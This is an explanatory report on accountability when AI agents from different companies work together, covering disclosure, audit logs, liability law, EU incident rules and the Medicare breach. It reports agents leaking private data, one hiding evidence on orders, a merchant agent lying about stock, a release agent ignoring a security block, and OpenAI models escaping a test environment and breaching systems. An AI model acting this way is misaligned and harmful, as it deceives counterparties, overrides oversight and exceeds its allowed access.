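Agents tend to share too much unless something prevents it. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents paste entire files into messages when a single fact would have been enough. Buyers' agents routinely revealed their private spending policies to sellers. Telling a model to be discreet only partly prevents leaks. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models summarising meetings for several people leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit privacy instructions.

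Sharing too little causes other problems. In one of the security scenarios, an incident commander's agent had private orders to cover up the cause of the incident. It told a forensics agent about a suspicious event but refused to send the supporting log entry, so the forensics agent could not test the claim. Both agents filed valid reports, but the reports gave different starting points for the incident.

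One way to limit leaks is to give an agent a separate context for each counterparty. The agent that negotiates with supplier A then has no access to supplier B's prices, so it cannot reveal them by accident. But it also cannot combine information from different conversations. If the purchasing agent kept its supplier and carrier conversations fully separate, neither context would contain both 15:00 and 17:00, and the delivery would fail even though one company had both times. Another program would need to receive the times, but not the prices, from both conversations and compare them.

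Placeholder tokens hide particular values from the agent, which writes `<CUSTOMER_ID>` or `<DOB>` where a customer's number or date of birth should go. A separate program holds the real values and inserts only those that the recipient may see. This protects the data even if someone tricks the agent into revealing everything it has. But the agent can't reason about a value it doesn't have. In the dispute over the $428 payment, an agent that saw only placeholders could not have compared the two postcodes, so the program would have had to do it. The program also becomes an attractive target because it holds all the real values.

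Selective disclosure lets an agent prove one fact from a record while keeping the rest private. In a shop scenario from the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, a shopper's agent wanted eight tents, but the merchant's agent offered only two display units and claimed that the rest had to wait for a restock in 18 days. When the shopper's agent pointed out that a public shipping board contradicted this, the merchant's agent refused to disclose the stock, and the shopper's agent gave up. The warehouse had 40 tents. Proof that at least eight were available would have settled the question without revealing the total.

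A simple form of selective disclosure works as follows:

1. A trusted issuer, such as an independent warehouse operator, adds a random number to each field of the stock record.
2. It converts each result into a hash, a short code that doesn't reveal the field, and signs the list of hashes.
3. The merchant sends the shopper the signed list, plus one field and its random number.
4. The shopper recomputes that field's hash and checks that it is on the list.

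This reveals the whole field, so the issuer would have to include a ready-made entry such as "eight or more available: yes". A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, is more flexible because it can show that a number is at least eight without revealing the number.

Both methods need compatible software on each side and an issuer that both companies trust. Even a valid proof can rest on a false or outdated record. The merchant's agent was hiding its stock and was unlikely to volunteer a proof, so the marketplace would have had to demand one. Repeated questions can also reveal the secret. If a seller can keep asking whether a buyer can pay a given amount, 15 yes-or-no answers are enough to find any limit between $0 and $20,000 to the nearest dollar. The buyer's system should therefore restrict how many such questions it answers.

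### Refusals that have force

The channel seems to matter much less than what the messages contain. Shekkizhar and colleagues replaced the A2A connection with direct message relays in some runs and found no systematic effect on outcomes. Differences between runs correlated with message length and the number of agents. Buyers' agents leaked their spending policies whichever channel they used.

The researchers conclude from the failures they saw that protocols need structured fields for capabilities, provenance and disclosure, but they didn't test whether agents do better with such fields. Engineers at GitHub reached a similar view from experience. Reid and colleagues quote them as attributing unreliable handoffs to "missing structure, not model capability".

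But even a perfectly structured message may have no force. In the software release described earlier, the security agent's "BLOCK" was only text, and the release agent shipped the code anyway. To make the refusal binding, the company could set up its release software to run only with the security agent's approval of that exact version. If the approval message were lost, the release would stop, whereas under the current setup a lost objection lets it go ahead. Stopping is usually the better mistake when a release is hard to undo.

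A few results support building rules into the system. In the sealed-bid auctions that Shekkizhar and colleagues ran, the system always awarded the sale to the highest authorised bid, so agents told to deceive gained nothing by doing so. In the group orders, a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued far more failed runs than retrying alone.

Between companies, a refusal is binding only if the refusing company controls something the other needs. Under A2A, a remote agent can end a task by rejecting it, but a client can only request cancellation. The supplier can also keep the goods, and the manufacturer can withhold payment or put conditions on its bookings.

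The manufacturer could have told the carrier to send the truck only after the supplier's agent had confirmed that same day that the goods would be ready. On Thursday the supplier's agent would have replied that they would be ready at 17:00. A truck leaving with the bearings then would have reached the factory at about 03:00 on Friday, three hours before the line stopped. However, this condition would let the supplier delay the truck by not answering, so the booking would also need a deadline and a person to call if it passes.

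## Joining separate logs into one account of events

The three companies in the bearings delivery might want to find out why the production line stopped. Each has a full log of what its own agent did. But the supplier's log uses the supplier's order number, the carrier's uses a booking number, and nothing in either log shows that they concern the same delivery. An attribution chain is the linked records that trace an outcome back to the actions, agents and principals that produced it. Reid and colleagues call the chain broken when nobody can join one company's records to another's.

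When separate logs can't be joined, a customer may be unable to prove a claim. In an example from Kühlewind and Birkholz's *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Even if all three agents kept perfect logs, the user can read only one of them. It shows a correct request going out and a wrong ticket coming back, which isn't enough to tell which company owes a refund.

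Reid and colleagues propose a federated audit infrastructure in which each organisation keeps and signs its own part of the log, and a shared identity system lets an investigator put the parts together.

### The parts of a joint record

Every agent needs an identity that other companies can check, which in practice is a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent signs its log entries with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. The manufacturer also signs a certificate stating that this public key belongs to its purchasing agent, what the agent may do, and when the certificate expires. An investigator can then trace a signed entry to an agent and the agent to a company.

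Anyone who steals the agent's private key can sign as the agent, so Kühlewind and Birkholz want credentials that normally expire quickly. They also suggest remote attestation, in which the machine supplies evidence of what software it was running when it made an entry. This would help if someone had secretly replaced the purchasing agent's software, but not if the genuine software made a mistake.

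A task identifier connects the log entries that belong to one job. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, each message carries an identifier for the whole job and another for the event that led to the message. The manufacturer would create the job's identifier when it ordered the bearings and send it to both the supplier and the carrier. Both companies' logs would then share that identifier, even though the two never exchange a message.

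A shared identifier can itself reveal information. In Eberhardt and Habiba's airline example, three competing hotels that received the same identifier could work out that they were dealing with the same group of stranded passengers. The airline could give each hotel a different identifier and keep the list that connects them, but then nobody could join the records without the airline's help.

Signed receipts give both sides evidence of a message. The supplier signs its message about the new ready time, and the manufacturer's software replies with a signed receipt containing the arrival time and a hash of the message. The supplier can then prove that the manufacturer received exactly that text, and the manufacturer can prove that the supplier sent it. The receipt should have separate fields for "received" and "accepted", because a reply such as "Noted" could mean either.

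A signature shows that a company committed to an entry, but as Reid and colleagues point out, the entry may still be false. The supplier's agent could sign "400 bearings packed" while the loading dock was empty. The signature would only stop the supplier from later denying that it made the statement.

Finally, each company links its own entries in a hash chain:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns text of any length into a 64-character code. Changing even one letter gives a completely different code. Because each code depends on the one before it, a change to Wednesday's entry changes every later code as well.

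A company that controls its own log can get around this by changing an entry and recalculating all the later codes, which makes the new chain consistent. It can also delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that still passes every check. The chain is evidence against the company that keeps it only if somebody else holds one of the codes.

The supplier could therefore attach its latest code to every message it sends. If it later changed its Wednesday promise from "ready Thursday 14:00" to "ready Thursday 17:00", the recalculated chain would no longer contain the code the manufacturer received on Thursday morning. But the supplier could still rewrite anything it had logged since its last message.

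It could also keep two chains and show a different one to each partner. A transparency log prevents this. It is an independent register that accepts signed entries or their hashes, never removes any, shows the same sequence to everyone allowed to read it, and returns a receipt for each addition.

Joining logs can't detect an event that nobody logged. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that agents log certain decisions before acting on them, to make such gaps less likely. If an agent logs a refusal only after the event, the entry can't show that the refusal stopped anything. For money transfers and other risky actions by high-risk systems, the proposal requires one entry before the action and one after it, so an interrupted action leaves the first entry without the second.

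Sharif also recommends logging from a separate program, such as the gateway that carries the agent's messages, because an agent that records itself could leave things out. This mostly protects a company from its own agent. The other companies still have to trust the gateway's owner, unless an outside organisation runs it.

### Three logs from the bearings delivery

Suppose the supplier's clock runs 40 seconds ahead of the other two. The manufacturer's server also crashed just after sending "Noted" and never logged the reply. The companies did use signatures and a common task identifier. Their logs for Thursday include these entries:

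| Log | Time on that company's clock | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 11:05:10 | Received new ready time, 17:00 |
| Manufacturer | Missing | Sent "Noted" |
| Supplier | 11:05:48 | Sent new ready time, 17:00 |
| Supplier | 11:05:54 | Received "Noted", which the manufacturer's agent had signed and dated 11:05:12 |
| Carrier | 15:30:00 | Truck left after 30 minutes' wait; goods not ready |

Sorted by time, the logs show the manufacturer receiving the message 38 seconds before the supplier sent it, so the two clocks must differ. The message and its reply put limits on the difference. If the supplier's clock is d seconds ahead, the supplier sent its message at 11:05:48 − d on the manufacturer's clock. That can't be later than 11:05:10, when the message arrived, so d is at least 38. The supplier received the reply at 11:05:54 − d, which can't be earlier than 11:05:12, when the manufacturer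 sent it, so d is at most 42.

An investigator who assumes a difference of 40 seconds is therefore wrong by at most two seconds. If both companies recorded their times honestly and neither clock drifted, the investigator can order any two entries in their logs that are more than two seconds apart.

The missing entry can also be recovered, because the supplier has the signed reply, including its wording, the identity of the agent that signed it and the timestamp the agent gave it. The manufacturer's hash chain would not reveal the omission, since the entry was never part of it. Sharif's proposal would require the agent to log the gap when it restarted, but doing so would not restore the lost reply.

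An investigator can also find the cause of the failure in the joined logs by using the task identifier to compare the truck's arrival time with the new ready time.

Other facts cannot be confirmed from the logs. Only the carrier recorded that the truck waited for 30 minutes, and its signature and hash chain would be valid even if the driver had left after ten. A gate at the supplier's warehouse that signed an entry for each arriving truck would provide a second source, although two companies could still agree on a false account and both sign it.

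The logs also can't show whether the purchasing agent looked at the tracking page on Thursday, because it may have looked without logging the visit. The carrier's web server might have recorded the request, but that record would help only if the carrier kept it and can connect it to that agent.

Even a complete account might not identify one agent as the cause. Reid and colleagues note that some outcomes arise from the interaction between agents and have no single point of failure. In the delivery, the joined record would show that none of the three agents broke a rule, but that there was a gap between their instructions.

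### Who should keep the record

The companies could let one of them keep a central log of everyone's entries, pay a neutral party to keep it, or keep separate logs and join them when a dispute arises.

| | One company keeps a central log | A neutral party keeps the log | Separate logs, joined on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One system to run, plus a connection for each partner | The same, plus the neutral party's fees | Little extra storage, but more work for each investigation |
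| Confidentiality | The keeper can read its partners' entries | The neutral party can read everything, unless the companies encrypt it | Each company reveals only the entries a dispute requires |
| Security | One break-in exposes everything; the keeper could alter entries | One break-in exposes everything; the keeper has less reason to alter entries | A break-in exposes one company's log; a company could lose or withhold entries |
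| Control of access | The keeper | The neutral party, under agreed rules | Each company, for its own log |

A central log suits a marketplace that already handles all the messages, but it suits the bearings delivery less well because the manufacturer would keep the evidence for a dispute about its own order. Joining separate logs on demand protects secrets best, but it works only if the companies agreed on identifiers and formats before anything went wrong.

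Companies that trade regularly may do best with a mixture, in which each company keeps its own full log entries and sends only their hashes to a neutral party. The hashes of a thousand entries take about 32 kilobytes, so storage costs almost nothing. If a company later refuses to hand over an entry, the neutral party's list shows that the entry exists, but the companies' contract still has to require them to hand it over.

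Sharif's format stores hashes of an agent's inputs and outputs in place of the text. The proposal assumes that nobody can recover the content from its hash, which is true of a long document but not of an entry that contains only a price. Anyone can compute the hash of every whole-dollar amount from $1 to $20,000 and see which one matches. Adding a secret random number to the entry before hashing it, as in selective disclosure, prevents this.

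Kühlewind and Birkholz describe an arrangement without a neutral party, in which each agent sends its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with, over their existing connection. The manufacturer and the supplier would then hold copies of each other's entries about the order. This adds little overhead, and the copies are hard to dispute. However, the supplier and the carrier had no connection, so neither would hold the other's records.

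Privacy law complicates all of these arrangements, because a company may have to delete personal data from a log. Under Sharif's proposal, the company replaces the deleted entry with a marker that contains the original hash, so the rest of the chain still passes its checks. The marker also records the deletion and the company's stated reason for it. A dishonest company could use the same procedure to remove an embarrassing entry, and its partner's copy might then be the only one left.

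### Standards for agent logs and identities

In December 2026, companies that want to join their agents' logs have several proposals but no finished standard. Sharif's proposal dates from 19 August, and Kühlewind and Birkholz's from 7 September. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that individuals submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has endorsed neither, and an Internet-Draft expires after six months unless its authors renew it.

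The two drafts deal with different parts of the problem. Sharif specifies a log format in detail, including its fields, hash formula and optional signatures, but each chain of log entries covers only one session of one agent. When an agent delegates work, its log names the other agent and includes a hash of the task description. An investigator can use these details to search the other company's log, but they don't join the two chains.

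Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft covers the boundary between companies. Its records show who gave authority to whom, and how an agent's permissions changed during a task. An investigator could use them to see whether the purchasing agent still had the power to accept new terms at 11:05. But the draft is an outline. Its field names are placeholders, and it lists specifications that still need to be written, such as the record formats and the way to pass a task identifier between companies. It is also meant for investigating failures after the event and doesn't address how to prevent them.

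Other drafts compete or overlap with them. In Hood's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), which was due to expire on 27 November, the log's operator signs the entries, so the agent under audit cannot forge its own trail. The log covers lifecycle events, such as an agent's creation and the withdrawal of its identity. A draft by Dembowski combines signed receipts and a hash chain with references between agents. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) defines a format for recording agents' conversations.

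If the supplier and the carrier use different log formats, an investigator still has to translate between them, even if both keep excellent logs. Reid and colleagues see the same danger for identities, since vendors may build incompatible systems and no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that the basic tools for checking who is behind an agent should be neutral infrastructure, like the system that turns website names into network addresses. The comparison is fair for looking up an agent's owner, but nobody has had to use that system to establish what an agent did.

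The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is focusing on identity and permissions. Its project began in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). On 27 October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles give each agent an identity of its own, which others can trace to whoever launched it. They also call for a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards don't fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide, and the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites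 comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now have to use for AI.)

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

American securities regulators have already tried to combine competitors' records into one account. An order may pass from one broker to another and then to several exchanges, each with its own log. For decades, regulators who wanted to trace an order had to request records from brokers through questionnaires known as blue sheets, which became an electronic system in the late 1980s. This system covers only completed trades, so it omits the cancelled orders that regulators need to detect some kinds of market manipulation.

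Joining the records was slow and often went wrong, according to the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that records can be linked only if they share "key fields". Some sources had no key fields in common, and others had fields too coarse to tell similar records apart, so regulators had to match records by hand. Companies that wait until a dispute to join their agents' logs will probably face the same problems.

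In 2012, two years after the Flash Crash, the SEC required the exchanges and FINRA, the body that regulates brokers, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. The SEC approved their plan in 2016. The exchanges and FINRA reported on 15 July 2024 that the system was fully in place.

Brokers and exchanges report each step in an order's life, including its receipt, routing, modification, cancellation and execution, under their own order numbers. The central system links these numbers from one step to the next, in what the plan calls a "daisy chain", and gives the whole order a single identifier. The same method could work for agents' logs if each company recorded both its own task number and its partner's. In the bearings delivery, the manufacturer's log would then connect the supplier's order to the carrier's booking without a common identifier. But one missing link would break the chain, whereas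 an identifier included in every message would still connect the remaining entries.

The system cost much more than planned. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the first approved budget for 2025 was over $248 million. One reason was the volume of data. The plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

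These figures leave out what the brokers spent on their own systems. Citadel Securities (2025), a large trading firm that opposes the way the SEC funds the trail, put the industry's implementation costs in the billions. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding order, and trade groups have since challenged its replacement.

Privacy caused just as much trouble, because the original plan was to collect customers' personal details along with their orders. Citadel Securities quoted two SEC commissioners who had compared the trail to something from a "dystopian surveillance state". A class action also disputes the SEC's authority to require the system. The law firm Katten reported in *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action, But Reporting Must Continue* that a Texas court paused the case in July 2025. The court later extended the pause to July 2026.

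The SEC gradually gave up requiring personal data. In 2020 it dropped the requirement to collect social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In 2025 it dropped names, addresses and years of birth for American customers, and in January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the old data. Regulators can still follow one customer's trading across several brokers with an anonymous code, but they have to ask a broker who the customer is. Companies that join their agent logs could similarly put codes in the joint record and keep names in their own files.

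In March 2026 the SEC (2026) also allowed the operators to delete all data more than three years old and to stop producing interim links between records unless a regulator asks for them, so even this central system now does some of its joining on demand. The SEC expected the package to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget.

The dispute over who should run the trail continues. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control. Katten's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC still considers the trail necessary but found it hard to administer with 29 joint owners. Congress would provide the money, but fees on the exchanges would recover it, and customers would probably pay part of it. The SEC's chairman had warned in August, in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* (Atkins, 2026), that the transition would probably last until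 late 2027.

The Consolidated Audit Trail shows that rivals' records can be joined on an enormous scale, but under conditions that most AI agents lack. The SEC could compel everyone to take part, and an order goes through a small number of well-defined steps, whereas a negotiation between agents can take any course. Only authorised regulatory staff may use the data, so the trail helps regulators reconstruct events but doesn't give the companies whose orders it contains a common record to consult.

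### Flight plans from competing drone services

Drone companies share much less data, and they share it before anything goes wrong. Each company plans its flights through a traffic service, and competing services have to keep their customers' drones apart. ASTM International published a standard for this, F3548, in 2021. The services share an index that lists which service has a flight planned in which block of airspace, and when. The details of each plan stay with the service that manages it.

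A service adds a new flight in four steps:

1. It asks the index which other services have flights in the same airspace at the same time.
2. It gets the details, and a version code for each plan, directly from those services.
3. It plans around the other flights and submits its own to the index, together with the version codes it has collected.
4. If a code is missing or out of date, the index rejects the flight, and the service has to fetch the current plan and try again.

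The version codes are the most useful idea here for AI agents. Only the service that manages a plan gives out its code, so a valid code shows that the other service has obtained the latest version. The index can check this without seeing the plan. Several services can run synchronised copies of the index, so no single competitor has to control it.

This has worked between competing companies. In July 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration authorised Zipline and Wing, two drone delivery firms, to fly in the same airspace near Dallas and keep their drones apart by exchanging flight plans.

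A similar rule could have saved the bearings delivery. Suppose the supplier's agent had needed the current version code of the truck booking to register a new ready time. To get the code, it would have had to ask the carrier's agent for the booking, which listed the truck's arrival as 15:00. Software could then have compared the two times and refused the change until someone rescheduled the truck.

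The index would be of little use in an investigation because it holds only current plans. To learn where the drones actually flew, an investigator would still need the services' own logs. The method also requires every plan to have the same form, a set of blocks of space and time that software can test for overlap. The three companies would first have to describe ready times, collection windows and truck arrivals in one agreed format, and the supplier and the carrier would need a reason to adopt it.

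## Who answers when a joint task goes wrong

Even with all three logs combined, the pump manufacturer would struggle to say who should pay for its stopped production line. All three companies contributed to the stoppage, but none did anything that seems bad enough to deserve the blame.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. In government, he wrote, so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. He argued for judging each official by their own contribution and by whether they acted out of ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected two common alternatives, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming the whole group.

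In the bearings delivery, nobody was in charge of all three companies. Because the agents are software, Thompson's approach has to apply instead to the people who wrote their instructions. None of those people had seen the other companies' instructions, so each could truthfully say they didn't know about the gap between the instructions.

### Causing harm, paying for it and explaining it

Lawyers usually test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened anyway. By that test, the stoppage had at least three causes. It would not have happened if the packing line had kept working, if the truck had waited about an hour and a half longer, or if the purchasing agent had looked at the tracking page on Thursday.

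Legal liability is a separate matter, which depends on what the companies promised each other and how carefully they acted. The supplier promised the goods for 14:00 and had them ready at 16:50, so it may have broken its contract, unless the reply "Noted" accepted the new time. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an electronic agent can bind its company even if no person reviews the deal. If "Noted" accepted the new time, the manufacturer could not reject it on the ground that no human had read the message.

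Even a supplier that broke its contract might owe nothing for the stopped line. In *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854, a carrier was late in delivering a mill's broken crankshaft, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier had not known that the mill would stop. English and American courts still apply this rule. A purchasing agent that hides the 06:00 stoppage to get a better price may therefore weaken its company's claim to compensation.

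A company can owe an explanation and some help repairing the damage without owing any money. The carrier probably did nothing wrong, but only it knows how long its truck waited, and only it could have found an earlier replacement. The threat of liability can discourage a company from explaining its part in a failure, since the explanation may give the other side evidence.

### Whether the usual doctrines fit a chain of agents

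In a blog post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Anita Srinivasan argues that current liability law assumes a single agent with a known developer, and that chains of agents from several companies don't fit that assumption. She discusses product liability, agency law and joint liability. American product liability law mostly concerns injuries and damaged property, so a flooded basement is a better test case for it than a stopped production line.

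Suppose a building owner asks an agent from company X to get a boiler repaired. X's agent picks company Y's agent to diagnose the fault, and Y's agent picks company Z's agent to order a new safety valve. Y's agent gives the pressure as "3", meaning 3 bar. Z's agent reads this as 3 pounds per square inch and orders a valve that opens at about a fifteenth of the right pressure. Water escapes and causes $90,000 of damage.

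Under the component parts doctrine, a company that assembles a product generally answers for the whole, while the maker of a sound component usually does not. Anita Srinivasan points out that the doctrine assumes a fixed set of parts chosen beforehand. X's developers chose neither Y nor Z, since their agent chose Y during the job and Y's agent then chose Z. A court would therefore have to decide whether X had assembled anything.

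Agency law holds employers responsible for what their employees do at work. Anita Srinivasan argues that the chain of authority breaks when agents delegate to other companies' agents, because no principal authorised the specific action. This is probably the weakest part of the argument, since an employer can be liable for acts it never authorised, as when a delivery driver runs a red light. Dickinson Wright notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, also treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. Y would then be responsible for its agent's message much as it would for a reading from its own faulty gauge.

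Joint liability applies when several wrongdoers together cause one injury, and courts can then divide the loss by fault. Suppose a court assigns 20% of the fault to X, 30% to Y and 50% to Z, but Z has gone bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the owner can collect the full $90,000 from X or Y, which can then try to recover part of it from the other. If each company owes only its own share, the owner receives

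20% × $90,000 + 30% × $90,000 = $45,000

American states differ on which rule they use, but under either one a court needs evidence to set the percentages. Anita Srinivasan argues that courts will often have none, because most systems keep no record of the instructions and data that pass between agents. If Y's message no longer exists, nobody can show whether Y's agent left out the unit or Z's agent ignored it.

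### How courts already deal with several companies

In *Summers v. Tice*, a California case from 1948, two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove which of them had hit him. The court required each hunter to prove that the shot wasn't his, and held both liable when neither could. This rule would not help the building owner if Y's agent had followed normal practice, because it relied on both hunters having been careless.

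Courts and tribunals have also refused to treat software as separately responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline to what the chatbot had told the customer. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, quotes a similar view from Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." Rieke and other speakers thought that ordinary negligence and product liability law could reach many companies, but they expected difficulties when several parties have modified an open-source model or when nobody intended what the agent did.

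The building owner therefore has a reasonable chance against X, the company it dealt with directly. It is much less clear how X, Y and Z would divide the loss. *Moffatt* involved one company and its own chatbot, but Dickinson Wright cites two American cases that reach further up the supply chain. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court let a job applicant pursue the vendor of an AI hiring tool as the employer's agent, and in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, another let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward. Neither ruling decided who was liable. Dynamic selection seems to complicate proof and the division of losses more than the basic principle that companies answer for their software.

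### What new laws and contracts change

Anita Srinivasan explains that under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. So X could not defend itself by telling the building owner that its agent had picked Y on its own.

Anita Srinivasan objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which of three companies loses this defence. Its wording seems to cover all three, since each developed or used an agent. The larger gap is that a company can lose this defence and still not be liable. X can argue that it took reasonable care, or that Z's agent caused the flood, and AB 316 has no rule for dividing the loss.

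Anita Srinivasan proposes presuming that the developer of the agent that organised the job is mainly responsible, unless it proves otherwise. The owner would then have one obvious company to sue, and the developer would have a strong reason to keep records and choose partners carefully. The developer might also limit its agent to a short list of approved partners, which would make failures easier to trace but could shut out smaller firms. Srinivasan's other proposals are compulsory logs at every handoff and verifiable identities for agents, which depend on the technical tools for joining logs.

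The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, deals only with hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would extend parts of the main federal hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Federal and state attorneys general could go to court to stop offenders.

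The bill had not passed as of 9 November, according to Dickinson Wright, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. It addresses a gap in existing hacking laws, which generally require intentional or knowing conduct. That is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, is already testing California's hacking law in a suit against OpenAI. The bill would not help with harms such as a late truck or a flooded basement.

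Contracts may move liability away from developers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term settles whether the provider or its customer pays, but it generally can't bind an outsider such as the building owner, who never agreed to it. The owner could still sue Y, and Y might then be unable to recover anything from the provider of its agent's model. In a long chain of contracts, the company with the least bargaining power may end up paying.

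### The EU's rules on logs and serious incidents

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring or critical infrastructure, to log events automatically. Companies that supply or use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The rules cover each system's own log and don't require several companies to use a common task identifier. An agent that orders bearings normally wouldn't count as high-risk, so the rules wouldn't apply to it.

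Article 73 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, according to *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy*, a guide in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna. The system may cause the harm indirectly, for instance when a person acts on its wrong recommendation.

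The provider has to report as soon as it finds that a causal link is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. A company that only uses the system must tell the provider what it knows.

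These duties could fail if agents from three companies caused a power cut together. Each provider would look for a link between the power cut and its own system, but would have only its own log to check. All three might reasonably conclude that their system had worked properly, and none would report it.

In 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on how to apply Article 73 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*). Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticised the draft guidance for assuming that one system causes an incident through one event. Their counterexamples include pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other and pushed up prices without any agreement, and the trading programs behind the Flash Crash of 2010. They want the guidance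 to cover interactions between systems and harm that builds up over many events, and to give outsiders and whistleblowers a way to report incidents.

The Commission could probably address much of this criticism without changing the law, since Article 73 already covers indirect harm. But it had not published the final guidance by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and it appears not to have done so by early December.

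It is also unclear whether Article 73 binds anyone yet. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with exceptions. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists all the exceptions, and Article 73 is not among them, so on a literal reading the reporting duty is in force. But the exceptions do include the rules that define high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that these rules apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a duty on providers of "high-risk" systems has little to apply to. When legislators reached their provisional deal, the law firm Pinsent Masons counted record-keeping and incident reporting among the delayed duties.

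The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, attributes them to late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states. Older systems may stay outside the Act for longer. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty, which already applies. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026),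 the AI Office will also receive some reports of serious incidents involving AI systems. Reports from three companies about one event could therefore go to different authorities, and someone would still have to connect them.

### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how a notice can fail even when one company clearly caused the harm. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test breached a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved non-public aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The portal held no individual patients' records.

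Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November:

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 29 |
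| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials have learned of it | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and said it spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts". During that time, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and did not mention the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026).

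OpenAI sent its email to a public address for reporting security weaknesses. Services Australia's staff found it in a daily check almost 36 hours later, and did not confirm the weakness until 15 September, after a weekend and several rounds of checks. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the matter reached Australia's cyber security centre the same day. The email described a "security vulnerability", and staff may at first have treated it as another tip to verify, although OpenAI was admitting that its own agent had already got in.

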